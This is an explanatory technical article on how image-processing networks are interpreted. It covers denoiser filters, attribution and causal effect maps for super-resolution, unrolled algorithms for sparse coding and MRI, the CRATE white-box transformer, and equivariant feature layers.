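$A_y$ describes only the filter that the network applied to one image. It does not show how the network arrived at that filter or which filter it will apply to the next image. Mohan and colleagues call their interpretations "very local", since small changes to the image switch some ReLUs and alter the matrix.

The two-pixel network's rule is readable from its weights. The network halves the contrast if the first pixel is brighter and removes it otherwise. The 20-layer denoiser has almost two million ReLUs for a 40-by-40-pixel patch. Their on-off pattern determines the filter, but no one has a short description of how the image determines the pattern.

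For transformers there is a further difficulty, because the weights that reproduce an output are not unique. Consider a function that averages two pixels and weights each by its share of the total brightness, a simplified form of attention:

$$f(y)=\frac{y_1}{y_1+y_2}\,y_1+\frac{y_2}{y_1+y_2}\,y_2$$

For the input (3, 1), the weights are 0.75 and 0.25 and the output is 2.5. The derivatives are 0.875 and −0.125, and multiplying them by the input also gives exactly 2.5. The second pixel contributes positively to the weighted average, but making it brighter lowers the output because it shifts weight away from the first. The derivatives therefore include both the filter's weights and the effect of the input on those weights. A ReLU network doesn't have this problem, because small changes to the input leave the filter unchanged. For a wrapped transformer, the Jacobian shows how the output responds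 to each pixel, but it may differ from the weights the attention layers use.

Theory says what the choice should be, even though it does not say how the network makes it. According to Kadkhodaie and colleagues, the Jacobian of an ideal denoiser is

$$\nabla f^\star(y)=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathrm{Cov}[x\mid y].$$

The weight between two pixels should therefore be proportional to how strongly their clean values vary together, given the noisy image. On a plain wall, neighbouring pixels have the same brightness, so each helps to estimate the other. Pixels on opposite sides of an edge may not, so the filter should not average across it. This rule applies to all images, and the near-optimal results on smooth artificial images suggest that networks can come close to it. The results on the disks show that networks also depart from it, in ways that can be found only by examining the trained network.

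Another approach is to look for what many local filters have in common. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Driven Mask Design for Self-Supervised Seismic Denoising*, Birnie and Ravasi (2023) trained a bias-free network on seismic recordings, for which no clean examples exist, to predict each hidden pixel from its neighbours. The network can reproduce only the signal if the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, but it learns to reproduce the noise as well if the noise extends over several pixels.

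Birnie and Ravasi averaged the absolute filter weights of 1,000 random output pixels to find the pixels from which a network could predict the noise. For artificial noise that they had smoothed over a small rectangle, the average map showed a rectangle of high weights. They then trained a new network with the high-weight pixels hidden, and it suppressed the noise in synthetic data and in two sets of field recordings. Averaging removes the variation that makes the filters adaptive, but the remaining pattern was enough to design a better denoiser.

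## Which input pixels a super-resolution network uses

A super-resolution network turns a small image into a larger, sharper one. At a scale factor of 4, each input pixel becomes a block of 16 output pixels, and many different blocks would shrink back to the same input pixel. The network therefore has to supply detail that its input lacks at that spot. Some of this detail comes from patterns learned in training, and some may come from elsewhere in the image. In a photo of an office building, for example, a window too blurred to make out may have a clearer copy ten windows away.

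In a network without additive constants, the exact local filters of the previous section would show how far away such information can come from, but super-resolution networks usually have these constants. A row of the Jacobian would also mostly show the obvious, because the brightness of an output pixel depends mainly on the input pixel at the same place.

### Turning a patch into one number

*Interpreting Super-Resolution Networks with Local Attribution Maps* (Gu and Dong, 2020) adapts integrated gradients to this problem. A *local attribution map* explains one small patch of the output, 16 by 16 pixels in the paper's experiments. Explaining the whole output would be uninformative, because every input pixel affects the output pixels at its own location.

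The patch still has 256 values, so it needs a scalar target. A classifier offers a class score, and the nearest equivalent here might seem to be the patch's total brightness. Gu and Dong instead add up the strength of the brightness changes in the patch, which measures how much edge and texture it contains:

$$D(Y)=\sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{patch}}\lvert\nabla Y_{ij}\rvert$$

Here $Y$ is the output image. A striped patch of four pixels in a row, with values 100, 140, 100 and 140, shows the difference between the two targets.

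| Patch | Total brightness | Sum of steps between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes: 100, 140, 100, 140 | 480 | 120 |
| Same stripes, 20 units brighter | 560 | 120 |
| Stripes blurred away: 120, 120, 120, 120 | 480 | 0 |
| Stripes halfway to black: 50, 70, 50, 70 | 240 | 60 |
| Black | 0 | 0 |

Total brightness is the same with and without the stripes, so an explanation based on it would miss them. The edge target differs between the two cases and is unaffected by a change in overall brightness.

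The last two rows show why a black image, a common baseline for classifiers, is a poor choice here. The stripes are present from the start of the straight line from black to the photograph and only gain contrast along it, so the attributions would largely explain why the picture isn't dark. Gu and Dong use a blurred copy of the input $I$ as the baseline, which keeps the colours and overall brightness and lacks only the fine detail.

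They also replace the straight line. Mixing a blurred and a sharp image produces artefacts that natural photographs don't have, so their path reduces the blur gradually:

$$\gamma(\alpha)=\omega(\sigma-\alpha\sigma)\otimes I$$

The symbol $\omega(\sigma)$ stands for a Gaussian blur of width $\sigma$, and $\otimes$ for applying it to the image. The path starts at full blur ($\alpha=0$) and ends at the original ($\alpha=1$). For a network $F$, the attribution of input pixel $i$ is

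$$R_i=\int_0^1 \frac{\partial D\big(F(\gamma(\alpha))\big)}{\partial \gamma(\alpha)_i}\,\frac{\partial \gamma(\alpha)_i}{\partial\alpha}\,d\alpha .$$

Conservation still holds, meaning the attributions add up to the difference in edge strength between the outputs for the sharp and blurred inputs. About 100 steps along the path are enough to approximate the integral.

The target measures how much edge a patch contains, whether or not the edges are correct. If a network produces diagonal stripes where a building has vertical ones, the map shows which pixels led to those diagonal stripes.

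### The diffusion index

To compare networks, Gu and Dong reduce each map to one number. They start from the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income, and apply it to the absolute attributions $g_i$ of the $n$ input pixels, whose mean is $\bar g$:

$$G=\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\lvert g_i-g_j\rvert}{2n^2\bar g},\qquad \mathrm{DI}=100\,(1-G)$$

DI is the *diffusion index*. For an input of four pixels with attributions 4, 0, 0 and 0, $G$ is 0.75 and the index is 25. With attributions 2, 2, 0 and 0, the index is 50, and with four equal attributions it is 100. An index of 19 therefore means that the attribution is as evenly spread as it would be if 19 percent of the pixels contributed equally and the rest contributed nothing.

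The formula for the diffusion index contains no distances, although people usually describe the index as the range of pixels a network uses. The attributions 2, 2, 0, 0 and 2, 0, 0, 2 get the same index, even though the nonzero pixels are further apart in the second set. Weak background attribution also raises the index a great deal. Adding 1 to every pixel in 4, 0, 0, 0 gives 5, 1, 1, 1, and the index rises from 25 to 62.5.

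Gu and Dong computed the index for 48 networks, 18 from the literature and 30 versions of FSRCNN and EDSR at different sizes. They measured quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), on the decibel scale of the previous section, and by a measure of perceptual similarity. Both measures had a correlation above 0.8 with the logarithm of the index. The table shows some of the networks. The receptive field is the area of the input that can affect an output pixel.

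| Network | Receptive field (pixels) | Diffusion index | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSRCNN | 17 × 17 | 0.8 | 20.30 |
| CARN | 45 × 45 | 1.8 | 21.27 |
| EDSR | 75 × 75 | 3.0 | 20.96 |
| RRDBNet | 703 × 703 | 13.4 | 20.96 |
| RNAN | whole image | 13.2 | 21.91 |
| SAN | whole image | 18.6 | 22.55 |

The networks at the extremes of the table fit the pattern, but those in the middle don't. RRDBNet has more than four times the index of EDSR and the same PSNR, while CARN has a lower index than either and a higher PSNR. RRDBNet and RNAN have almost the same index, but their PSNRs differ by nearly a decibel. Gu and Dong also found wide maps for patches where the network had drawn the wrong texture.

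The choice of networks and test images probably made the correlation stronger. Most of the 48 networks are larger or smaller versions of two designs, and a larger network may do better for reasons unrelated to range. Gu and Dong picked the 150 test images because networks did badly and differed widely on them. The maps were widest for images with regular stripes and grids, where the same pattern recurs far away, and narrow for people and animals.

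### Patches that make the result worse

An attribution map can't show whether a distant pixel helped or misled the network. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Low-level Vision Models with Causal Effect Maps*, measure this by intervention. They divide a 256-by-256 image into 1,024 small patches, replace one patch at a time with content from other photographs, and record how the quality of a chosen output region $R$ changes. The effect of patch $p_i$ is

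$$\phi[p_i]=M_R\big(F(I)\big)-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}M_R\big(F(I_{[p_i\leftarrow x_t]})\big),$$

where $M_R$ is the PSNR of the region and $x_1,\dots,x_T$ are the replacements. A positive value means that the original patch helped. A negative one means that random content in its place would, on average, have given a better result.

The replacements go through the same shrinking, noise or rain as the image, so that only the content changes. Hu and colleagues rejected the simpler options of blacking out a patch, which creates a hard edge that disturbs the network, and blurring it, which changes nothing if the patch is already smooth. With 500 replacements per patch, one map takes 512,000 runs of the network, or about ten hours for a large transformer. A faster version tries three replacements for every patch, then 50 more only where the PSNR changed by at least 0.01 decibels. It needs 4.9 percent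 of the runs, and its maps agree with the full ones to about 83 percent.

Hu and colleagues overstate the contrast between their method and Gu and Dong's when they call theirs causal and the other correlational, since a gradient also describes how the output responds to a change in the input. The choice of scalar target matters more. Hu and colleagues use PSNR, which compares the output with the true image, so their causal effect map can identify input patches that lower PSNR, but only when the true image is available.

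There were many harmful patches. The table gives averages over Gu and Dong's 150 test images.

| Super-resolution network | Patches that help | Patches that harm | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRCNN | 3.1% | 0.1% | 96.8% |
| EDSR | 7.9% | 3.4% | 88.7% |
| SwinIR | 22.9% | 18.8% | 58.4% |
| DRLN | 23.5% | 27.8% | 48.7% |
| SAN | 27.5% | 24.4% | 48.1% |
| RCAN | 31.1% | 21.4% | 47.6% |

Networks that use more of the image also use more patches that worsen their output, and in DRLN the harmful patches outnumber the helpful ones. These comparisons give a patch with a tiny effect the same weight as one with a large effect. For RCAN, the most harmful patch lowered reconstruction quality by 0.31 decibels on average, while the most helpful one raised it by 1.17.

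The harm can be much greater in individual images. In one example, a single patch lowered PSNR by 4.98 decibels for SAN and 3.43 for RCAN, but no patch lowered it by more than 0.31 for SwinIR. Hu and colleagues then took one pixel from RCAN's most harmful patch and adjusted its colour over 2,000 steps to bring the output closer to the true image. The PSNR rose by 5.13 decibels, and the network produced the correct texture. This shows that RCAN's output can depend heavily on one distant pixel. It is weaker evidence that the pixel's original colour was misleading, because an optimiser given the true image might find a helpful colour for many pixels. The 3.43-decibel drop is better evidence of that, since it was measured using random replacements.

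The team traced the problem to RCAN's global pooling, which averages each internal feature map over the whole image, so any region can affect every other. When they averaged over 16-by-16 blocks instead, the worst patch did much less damage.

The same architecture can also use very different amounts of its input for different tasks. When Hu and colleagues trained RCAN to remove noise, 94.6 percent of patches had no effect on the chosen region, twice the share in super-resolution. This fits the denoising filters in the previous section, which average over nearby pixels. Hu and colleagues also trained one network on super-resolution, noise removal and rain removal together, and it used mainly nearby pixels for all three.

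### How later papers use the maps

Papers that propose new super-resolution architectures now routinely include local attribution maps. *Emulating Self-attention with Convolution for Efficient Image Super-Resolution* (2025) presents the widest map and the highest diffusion index as proof that its network captures long-range dependencies. *UCAN* (2026) equates the size of the highlighted area with a model's ability to aggregate information, and credits that ability for better reconstructions.

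The comparisons often rest on a few images. *SP-MoMamba* (Zou, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports an index of 24.36 for its network on a picture of birds, against 19.28 and 23.91 for two competitors. The network's index was about twice as high on two other pictures, at 45.53 and 48.24, while its lead over the closer competitor on the bird picture was 2 percent. That competitor, MambaIRv2, had a higher PSNR on Urban100 at a scale factor of 4, with 26.82 decibels against 26.76. Urban100 is a set of city photographs full of repeated structures, where distant information should help most. The *SP-MoMamba* network did better on the other four test sets.

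In *HIMOSA*, Liu, Wan and colleagues (2025) use attribution maps and causal effect maps on satellite and aerial images. They take their network's wider attribution map and higher diffusion index as confirmation that its attention mechanism "enhances the interpretability and reliability of the reconstruction process". They also use causal effect maps to criticise a competitor that draws on a wider area, because most of that area makes its result worse. This criticism undermines their argument for their own network, since a wide attribution map alone can't rule out the same fault there.

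### Pixels or centimetres

A drone study shows another problem with counting pixels. Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *MultiAltitudeSR*, trained one network to sharpen photographs of crops taken from different heights. They measured the radius of the circle, centred on the attribution, that contains half of the attribution. The radius shrank from 15.28 pixels at 20 metres to 5.38 pixels at 70 metres, so the network appears to have used far less context at the greater height.

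| | From 20 m | From 70 m |
|---|---|---|
| Ground covered by one pixel | 5.5 mm | 19.9 mm |
| Input size | 77 × 77 pixels | 21 × 21 pixels |
| Radius holding half the attribution, in pixels | 15.28 | 5.38 |
| The same radius on the ground | 8.4 cm | 10.7 cm |
| Perceptual error of the result (lower is better) | 0.22 | 0.43 |

A pixel covers more ground in an image taken from higher up, and the radius grew slightly when measured on the ground. The size of the inputs also limits the radius. Both inputs show a square of ground about 42 centimetres wide, and a circle of radius 15 pixels around the centre would cover the entire input taken from 70 metres.

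Jiang and colleagues conclude that the network adapts the number of pixels it uses so that it draws on a similar physical area at every height. The network also receives the ground size of a pixel as input. They measured the radius of the region it uses only with this input present, so we can't tell whether the input causes the adaptation.

The last row shows that image quality depended more on the amount of detail in the input pixels than on the area they covered. At 70 metres, the network used a slightly larger piece of ground but produced a much worse image, because it had to generate about 36 output pixels for each input pixel.

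### What would show that a wider range helps

The evidence so far suggests only that networks that can use distant pixels tend to do better on images with repeated patterns. It doesn't support ranking two good networks by their diffusion index. To justify such a ranking, researchers would have to vary the range of pixels a network uses while keeping the rest of the design, the number of weights and the training data the same, then compare quality over many images. The mixed training came close to such an experiment. SwinIR and RCAN lost their long range in super-resolution, and their quality fell more there than in the other tasks. But learning three tasks at once could have lowered the quality even if their range had not changed.

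One could test whether distant pixels help a single trained network by replacing everything outside a region around the patch and widening that region step by step. If quality keeps rising, the distant pixels help. Causal effect maps don't fully answer this question because they replace one patch at a time. If a facade contains two clear copies of a window and the network can use either, replacing just one may change nothing, so both would appear irrelevant on the map.

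A wide map does not support the separate claim that it is "more interpretable". A map that highlights a fifth of the image is, if anything, harder to read than one that highlights three windows. A map should be judged by whether the highlighted pixels are the ones that affect the patch. Hu and colleagues note that their maps have shapes very similar to Gu and Dong's, which is encouraging, but they compared the two by eye.

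A measured comparison would also depend on the replacement patches. The shares of helpful and harmful patches barely changed when Hu and colleagues took replacements from a second photo collection, but the maps were completely different when the replacements came from the image itself. They regard the second option as biased, but it also tests something different, such as whether a particular window matters when another window from the same building replaces it. Tests on classifiers have a similar problem. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) found that the order of the two best heatmap methods for breast MRI scans depended on what replaced the deleted regions.

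Researchers could reduce this dependence by testing maps on images where they know which pixels the network needs. They could blur a pattern beyond recovery in one place and leave a single clear copy at a known distance. If the network restores the pattern correctly with the copy present but fails without it, a faithful map must highlight the copy.

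## Networks built so that each step is a known operation

Engineers had mathematical methods for sharpening images before they trained networks to do it. They assumed that a sharp image is a sum of a few patterns from a known collection, and searched for patterns whose sum, once blurred and shrunk, matches the small input image. The search repeats a few simple operations, each with a known purpose. A network can use operations of the same form as its layers and learn only some of their numbers, so its designers know what each layer is for before training. Forecasting networks with built-in trend and seasonal parts follow the same idea, as do Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which put a readable curve on every connection. In all of these designs, training can change what a part does, so that its name no longer describes it.

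### Iterative soft thresholding

Let $y$ be the measurements, let the columns of a matrix $D$ be the patterns as they would appear in the measurements, and let $z$ hold the amount of each pattern. Shlezinger, Segarra and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Unfolding*, write super-resolution as the problem of minimising

$$F(z)=\tfrac12\lVert y-Dz\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the misfit to the measurements. The second is the sum of the absolute amounts, which pushes most of them to zero. Statisticians call this problem the Lasso. The *iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm* (ISTA) solves it by repeating one step:

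$$z^{(t+1)}=\mathrm{ST}\Big(z^{(t)}+\tfrac1L D^\top\big(y-Dz^{(t)}\big),\ \tfrac{\lambda}{L}\Big),\qquad \mathrm{ST}(a,u)=\mathrm{sign}(a)\max(|a|-u,0)$$

Each step computes the part of $y$ that the current amounts leave unexplained, adjusts each amount according to how well its pattern matches that part, then moves all the amounts towards zero by a fixed threshold. The constant $L$ is the largest eigenvalue of $D^\top D$ and keeps the steps small enough for the method to converge.

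In the weather dictionary from the first section, the patterns are (1, 0) for rain, (0, 1) for wind and (0.6, 0.8) for storms, so $L$ is 2. With $\lambda=1$, the threshold is 0.5. For the measurement (3, 4), the patterns' match scores are 3, 4 and 5. Halving the scores gives 1.5, 2 and 2.5, and subtracting the threshold leaves 1, 1.5 and 2.

| Iteration | Rain | Wind | Storm | Objective $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
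| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 5.225 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.45 | 2.1 | 5.181 |
| 21 | 0 | 0 | 3.89 | 4.506 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4.5 |

The algorithm finds that a storm alone explains the measurement, but it takes 21 steps to remove the other two patterns. The penalty makes the final amount 4 instead of 5.

### Turning iterations into layers

Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, noticed that an ISTA step has the same form as a network layer, with a linear operation followed by a simple nonlinear one. They wrote out a fixed number of steps as layers and trained the weights:

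$$z^{(t+1)}=\mathrm{ST}\big(W_y^{(t)}y+W_z^{(t)}z^{(t)},\ \theta^{(t)}\big)$$

Each layer is exactly one ISTA step when $W_y=D^\top/L$, $W_z=I-D^\top D/L$ and $\theta=\lambda/L$. Training can then move the weights away from these values. This technique is called *unrolling* or unfolding, and the resulting network is called LISTA (learned ISTA). LISTA gets closer to the solution than ISTA does in the same number of steps.

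An unrolled network keeps the form of its algorithm, but its weights can move far from the algorithm's. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) describes a trained network of this kind as an algorithm with parameters optimised for the task, and on that basis credits unrolling with overcoming the lack of interpretability in conventional networks. In the weather example, however, a single layer with $W_y=4D^\top$ and a threshold of 16 scales the scores 3, 4 and 5 to 12, 16 and 20, then thresholds them to 0, 0 and 4, which is the correct answer in one step instead of 21. This shortcut suits only one kind of input. For the measurement (3, 0), the same layer outputs zero, whereas ISTA correctly recovers 2 units of rain.

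Ablin, Moreau and colleagues (2019), in *Learning step sizes for unfolded sparse coding*, worked out when this can't happen. They write a layer as

$$z^{(t+1)}=\mathrm{ST}\big(z^{(t)}-\alpha W^\top(Dz^{(t)}-y),\ \beta\lambda\big).$$

An ISTA step leaves a correct solution unchanged. Only layers with $\frac{\alpha}{\beta}W=D$ provably do this for every input, and such a layer is an ISTA step with a different step size. The shortcut has $W=D$ and $\alpha/\beta=\frac14$, so it fails this condition, and a second copy of it would turn the correct answer (0, 0, 4) into zero. Therefore, if a LISTA network's output converges to the Lasso solution as layers are added, and its parameters also converge, its deep layers must approach ISTA steps. A trained 40-layer network behaved this way.

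The theorem doesn't restrict the early layers, and it assumes the network solves the Lasso. Ablin and colleagues trained theirs to minimise $F$, whereas most researchers train such networks to match known correct answers. According to *Learned iterative networks* (2025), the task such a network performs depends largely on how it is trained.

Learning fewer numbers gives a stronger guarantee about what each layer does. Ablin and colleagues built a version that learns only one step size per layer, whereas a LISTA layer for 64 measurements and 256 patterns learns 16,386 numbers. Their version performed better than LISTA when the solutions were very sparse and worse when they were less sparse. *Unrolled RF Holographic Imaging* (2026) learns a step size and a threshold per layer, which can be used directly in an existing ISTA program. In these networks, every layer is still a thresholding step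 with the known patterns, whatever the training data.

### Reconstructing MRI scans

Most unrolled networks in use learn far more than step sizes. An MRI scanner measures an image's spatial frequencies, and it finishes sooner if it skips most of them, which leaves many possible images. The classical approach minimises

$$\tfrac12\lVert Ax-y\rVert^2+\lambda\,\mathcal R(x),$$

where $A$ converts an image $x$ into the frequencies that the scanner measured, and the regulariser $\mathcal R$ is small for plausible images. As *Scalable Unrolled Chains for MRI Reconstruction* (2026) sets out, an unrolled network replaces the iterations with a chain of *cascades*:

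$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta_t A^*(Ax_t-y)+\mathrm{CNN}_t(x_t)$$

The middle term, called data consistency, corrects the image wherever it disagrees with the measurements. The convolutional network supplies everything else. Suppose the scanner measured only the sum of two pixels, which is 10, and the current image is (3, 5). With $\eta=\frac12$, data consistency changes the image to (4, 6). The sum is now right, but the difference between the pixels is still 2, and only the learned network can change it.

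A well-known early design is the variational network that Hammernik and colleagues published in 2018. It has ten steps and 131,050 parameters. Each step has 48 learned filters, each with its own learned response curve. On knee scans with about a quarter of the usual measurements, the network produced better images than the standard methods of the time, in about a fifth of a second. Each step applies its filters, the response curves and then the same filters in reverse, so anyone can write down the regulariser whose gradient it follows. But each step has its own regulariser, so the network doesn't minimise a single objective.

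ADMM-Net instead unrolls the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), an algorithm that splits a problem into easier parts, solves them in turn and tracks how far the partial solutions disagree. MoDL uses the same denoiser $\mathcal D$ in every block. According to *Pruning Unrolled Networks (PUN) at Initialization for MRI Reconstruction Improves Generalization* (2024), MoDL's regulariser is $\lVert x-\mathcal D(x)\rVert^2$, so one could compute the same objective after every block and check whether it falls.

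Newer designs are harder to read as algorithms. In *SDUM* (2025), each cascade contains a transformer that reconstructs the image and a second network that estimates the sensitivity of the scanner's coils. Cascades also receive internal features from earlier cascades, so unlike in the original algorithm, the intermediate image is not a complete record of what one step passes to the next.

Even the simpler designs don't improve the image at every step. In *FLAT*, Qi, Gupta and colleagues (2025) show that image quality in popular unrolled MRI networks rises and falls from one cascade to the next, and that some late cascades produce poor images. They attribute this to training that compares only the final image with the correct one. *Robust Stochastically-Descending Unrolled Networks* (2023) had already given the same explanation for unrolled networks generally, and found them sensitive to disturbances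 in a layer's output. It adds a training constraint that requires each layer to make progress on average.

Qi and colleagues fix the step sizes in advance and train every cascade to move along a straight line from the first rough image to the correct one, so the intermediate images improve steadily. With one-eighth of the usual measurements, the final images were either significantly better than those from the other methods or among the top three on two sets of brain scans. In *Comprehensive Examination of Unrolled Networks for Solving Linear Inverse Problems* (2025), a loss on every layer's output also gave a better final result than a loss on the last layer alone.

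Steady improvement makes the intermediate images easier to interpret, but it doesn't show that the cascades minimise the original objective, since training prescribes the path they follow. They may not need to. Shlezinger and colleagues point out that such objectives are only stand-ins for what people want, so stopping an algorithm early changes its answer without necessarily making it worse. A layer that raises the objective may likewise still improve the scan. The data-consistency step in each cascade is a known operation, but the learned part needs the same analysis as any other network.

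### A transformer derived from an objective

Unrolling usually starts from a known algorithm for a known problem. Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, instead started from an objective for a network's internal representation and derived a transformer from it. They call the result CRATE and describe it as fully mathematically interpretable.

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each one by a vector, its token. Let the columns of $Z$ be the $N$ tokens, each with $d$ numbers. The objective uses the *coding rate*, an estimate of how much information it takes to store the tokens to within a precision $\epsilon$:

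$$R(Z)=\tfrac12\log\det\Big(I+\tfrac{d}{N\epsilon^2}ZZ^\top\Big)$$

The rate is high when the tokens spread out in many directions. CRATE also has $K$ learned subspaces with bases $U_1,\dots,U_K$, and $R^c$ is the sum of the coding rates of the tokens projected onto each of them. The network should maximise

$$R(Z)-R^c(Z;U)-\lambda\lVert Z\rVert_0,$$

where the last term counts the nonzero entries. Good tokens are thus spread out overall, compact within each subspace, and mostly zero.

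Each layer takes two steps. The first is meant to lower $R^c$ by gradient descent. After some approximations, Yu and colleagues arrive at a form of attention in which each token moves towards similar tokens in each subspace:

$$Z^{\ell+1/2}=Z^\ell+\mathrm{MSSA}(Z^\ell),\qquad \mathrm{MSSA}(Z)\propto\sum_k U_kU_k^\top Z\,\mathrm{softmax}\big((U_k^\top Z)^\top U_k^\top Z\big)$$

The softmax turns the similarities into weights that sum to one. The second step is an ISTA step with a learned dictionary $D$, which makes the tokens sparse:

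$$Z^{\ell+1}=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(Z^{\ell+1/2}+\eta D^\top(Z^{\ell+1/2}-DZ^{\ell+1/2})-\eta\lambda\big)$$

This step uses ReLU instead of soft thresholding because the amounts are not allowed to be negative. It replaces the fully connected block (the MLP) in an ordinary transformer.

### Do the layers lower the objective?

Yu and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet images per measurement. In the trained network, both $R^c$ and the share of nonzero entries fell from layer to layer "in most cases". An untrained network did worse, so the layers seemed to learn their intended operations through training.

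Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, found a mistake in the first step. A single token with one coordinate $z$ is enough to show it. With all constants equal to 1, the rate is $R^c=\frac12\ln(1+z^2)$ and its gradient is

$$\frac{z}{1+z^2}\approx z-z^3 .$$

The implemented step keeps only the second term, which has the opposite sign. It also replaces the similarity $z^2$ with a softmax, which equals 1 for a single token.

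| Step from $z=1$ | New $z$ | New $R^c$ (was 0.35) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient step | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| Step as CRATE implements it | 2 | 0.80 |

The attention step should compress each token, but the implemented version doubles it. In Yu and colleagues' derivation, the old tokens shrink before the attention output is added, whereas the layer they implemented leaves them at full size. When Hu, Zou and Xu stacked 12 of these attention steps with random bases, $R^c$, which compression should lower, rose at every step.

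The complete network behaves better, at least before training. With random weights, the whole objective improved through the first nine of 12 layers and then worsened. Hu, Zou and Xu suspect that the ReLU in the second step also compresses the tokens, which compensates for the first step. As training went on, though, the objective got worse at almost every layer. They suggest that strong compression discards information the classifier needs.

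The two studies' results differ on the effect of training, perhaps because they measured different things. Yu and colleagues plotted compression and sparsity separately and left out $R(Z)$, while the later study combined all three terms and used smaller images. Comparing layers is also difficult because each layer has its own bases, so $R^c$ can fall from one layer to the next just because the bases changed. A cleaner test would compute $R^c$ before and after the attention step of a trained layer, using that layer's bases both times.

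The objective is somewhat related to how well the networks perform. Hu, Zou and Xu trained 64 networks of the CRATE family, half with 384 numbers per token and half with 768. Among the narrower networks, a better objective value was correlated with a smaller gap between training and validation loss (rank correlation 0.445), and this correlation was stronger than for any other measure tested. Adding the objective to the training loss raised accuracy slightly, from 86.67 to 86.79 percent for CRATE on the CIFAR-10 image collection.

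Later work has mostly repeated the original claim. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) states that each layer "consistently decreases" compression and sparsity measures, a stronger claim than the original, which said "in most cases". *Interpretable and Sparse Linear Attention with Decoupled Membership-Subspace Modeling via MCR2 Objective* (2026) describes the approach as having full mathematical interpretability.

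Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining*, derived a new layer from the same objective using ADMM. They moved the term $R(Z)$ into the training loss, and the sparsity step became a plain ReLU without a dictionary. Their layer gives the old tokens a weight below one, so it keeps the shrinking that CRATE's implementation lost. It has about 31 percent fewer parameters than CRATE and reached 88.88 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, against CRATE's 89.18. However, training adjusts the weights that ADMM prescribes for combining the parts of each step. Their experiments compare accuracy, size and training loss but don't check whether each trained layer lowers the objective.

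Accuracy can't replace that check, because an ordinary vision transformer works just as well even though its attention wasn't derived from an objective. Bai and colleagues also replaced every MLP in such a transformer with a ReLU. With help from a teacher network during training, the small version's accuracy went from 93.58 to 93.67 percent with a third of the parameters.

### Features that rotate with the object

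A different kind of built-in structure fixes how the features respond to a change in the input, and leaves the individual layers free. A function $f$ is *equivariant* to a set of transformations if transforming its input has a matching effect on its output:

$$f(T_\theta x)=F_\theta f(x)$$

Here $T_\theta$ might rotate an object by the angle $\theta$, and $F_\theta$ is the corresponding change to the features. If $F_\theta$ changes nothing, the features are *invariant*. Convolutional layers are equivariant to shifts, apart from effects at the image border, but not in general to rotations or changes in lighting.

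Worrall, Garbin and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretable Transformations with Encoder-Decoder Networks*, choose $F_\theta$ themselves and train the rest of the network to fit it. An encoder turns the image into a feature vector, a *feature transform layer* multiplies the vector by a known matrix, and a decoder draws the transformed object. The matrix consists of small rotation matrices, each of which acts on its own group of features:

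$$F_\theta=\begin{pmatrix}R_{\theta_1}&&\\&\ddots&\\&&R_{\theta_n}\end{pmatrix}$$

The layer turns an object by 90 degrees by changing one pair of features from (3, 4) to (−4, 3) and another from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The angles of successive turns add, so $R_{30^\circ}R_{60^\circ}=R_{90^\circ}$. The length of the first pair stays 5, and the dot product of the two pairs stays 3. These quantities don't depend on the object's orientation, so a classifier can use them. For changes that don't repeat, such as stretching, the designers map the range of values onto half a circle.

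Training requires pairs of images and the known transformation between them. It minimises

$$\sum_i \ell\big(\mathrm{dec}(F_{\theta_i}\,\mathrm{enc}(x_i)),\ \tilde x_i\big),$$

where $\tilde x_i$ is the correct transformed image. For handwritten digits, the network had 510 features, made up of 85 copies of three pairs, one pair each for rotation, horizontal scaling and vertical scaling. After training, changing one angle changed only the corresponding property of the digit, though the network struggled with enlarged digits.

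A harder test used 1,000 computer-generated faces, each in 240 combinations of pose and lighting. The network could turn and relight new faces, but it lost fine detail and slightly changed the face's shape. Lighting still looked realistic beyond the range in the training data, whereas large turns distorted the nose and chin.

The loss compares pictures, so it doesn't require the features to be exactly equivariant. The encoder could give a turned face different features from those the matrix predicts, as long as the decoder produces the same picture from both. Worrall and colleagues therefore compared the supposedly invariant quantities across views of the same face. These were stable under changes of lighting and moderate turns, but under large turns the features of one person could differ as much as those of two people. The matrix is a known operation at every angle, but it reliably corresponds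 to turning the face only within the range of the training data.

Lenc and Vedaldi (2015), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, had looked for such matrices in networks not designed to have them. They fitted a linear map between a layer's features for an original image and for its flipped, rotated or rescaled version, then tested whether the rest of the network could still classify the altered image after the map had corrected its features. This often worked, more readily in earlier convolutional layers than in later ones, so ordinary training produces some of this structure by itself. Worrall and colleagues object that fitting a map afterwards is slow and inexact, and that a map for chairs may not work for bananas.

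### Separate factors in a trained network

*A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations* (Esser, Rombach and Ommer, 2020) also leaves the original network unchanged but allows the map to be nonlinear. Its network $T$ translates a layer's activations $z$ into a vector of the same size, divided into named factors such as "digit" and "colour" and a residual for everything else. Because $T$ is invertible, a user can replace the colour factor with another image's, translate the result back with $T^{-1}$, and run the remaining layers to see what changes.

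The designers define a factor by supplying pairs of images that share one property, such as two pictures of the same digit. Training makes the chosen factor similar within each pair and the other factors unrelated, and it gives every factor a standard normal distribution. If there are no suitable pairs, a user can draw two sketches that differ in one property, such as one with round lines and one with angular lines. A style-transfer program then applies both styles to existing photographs to produce the pairs.

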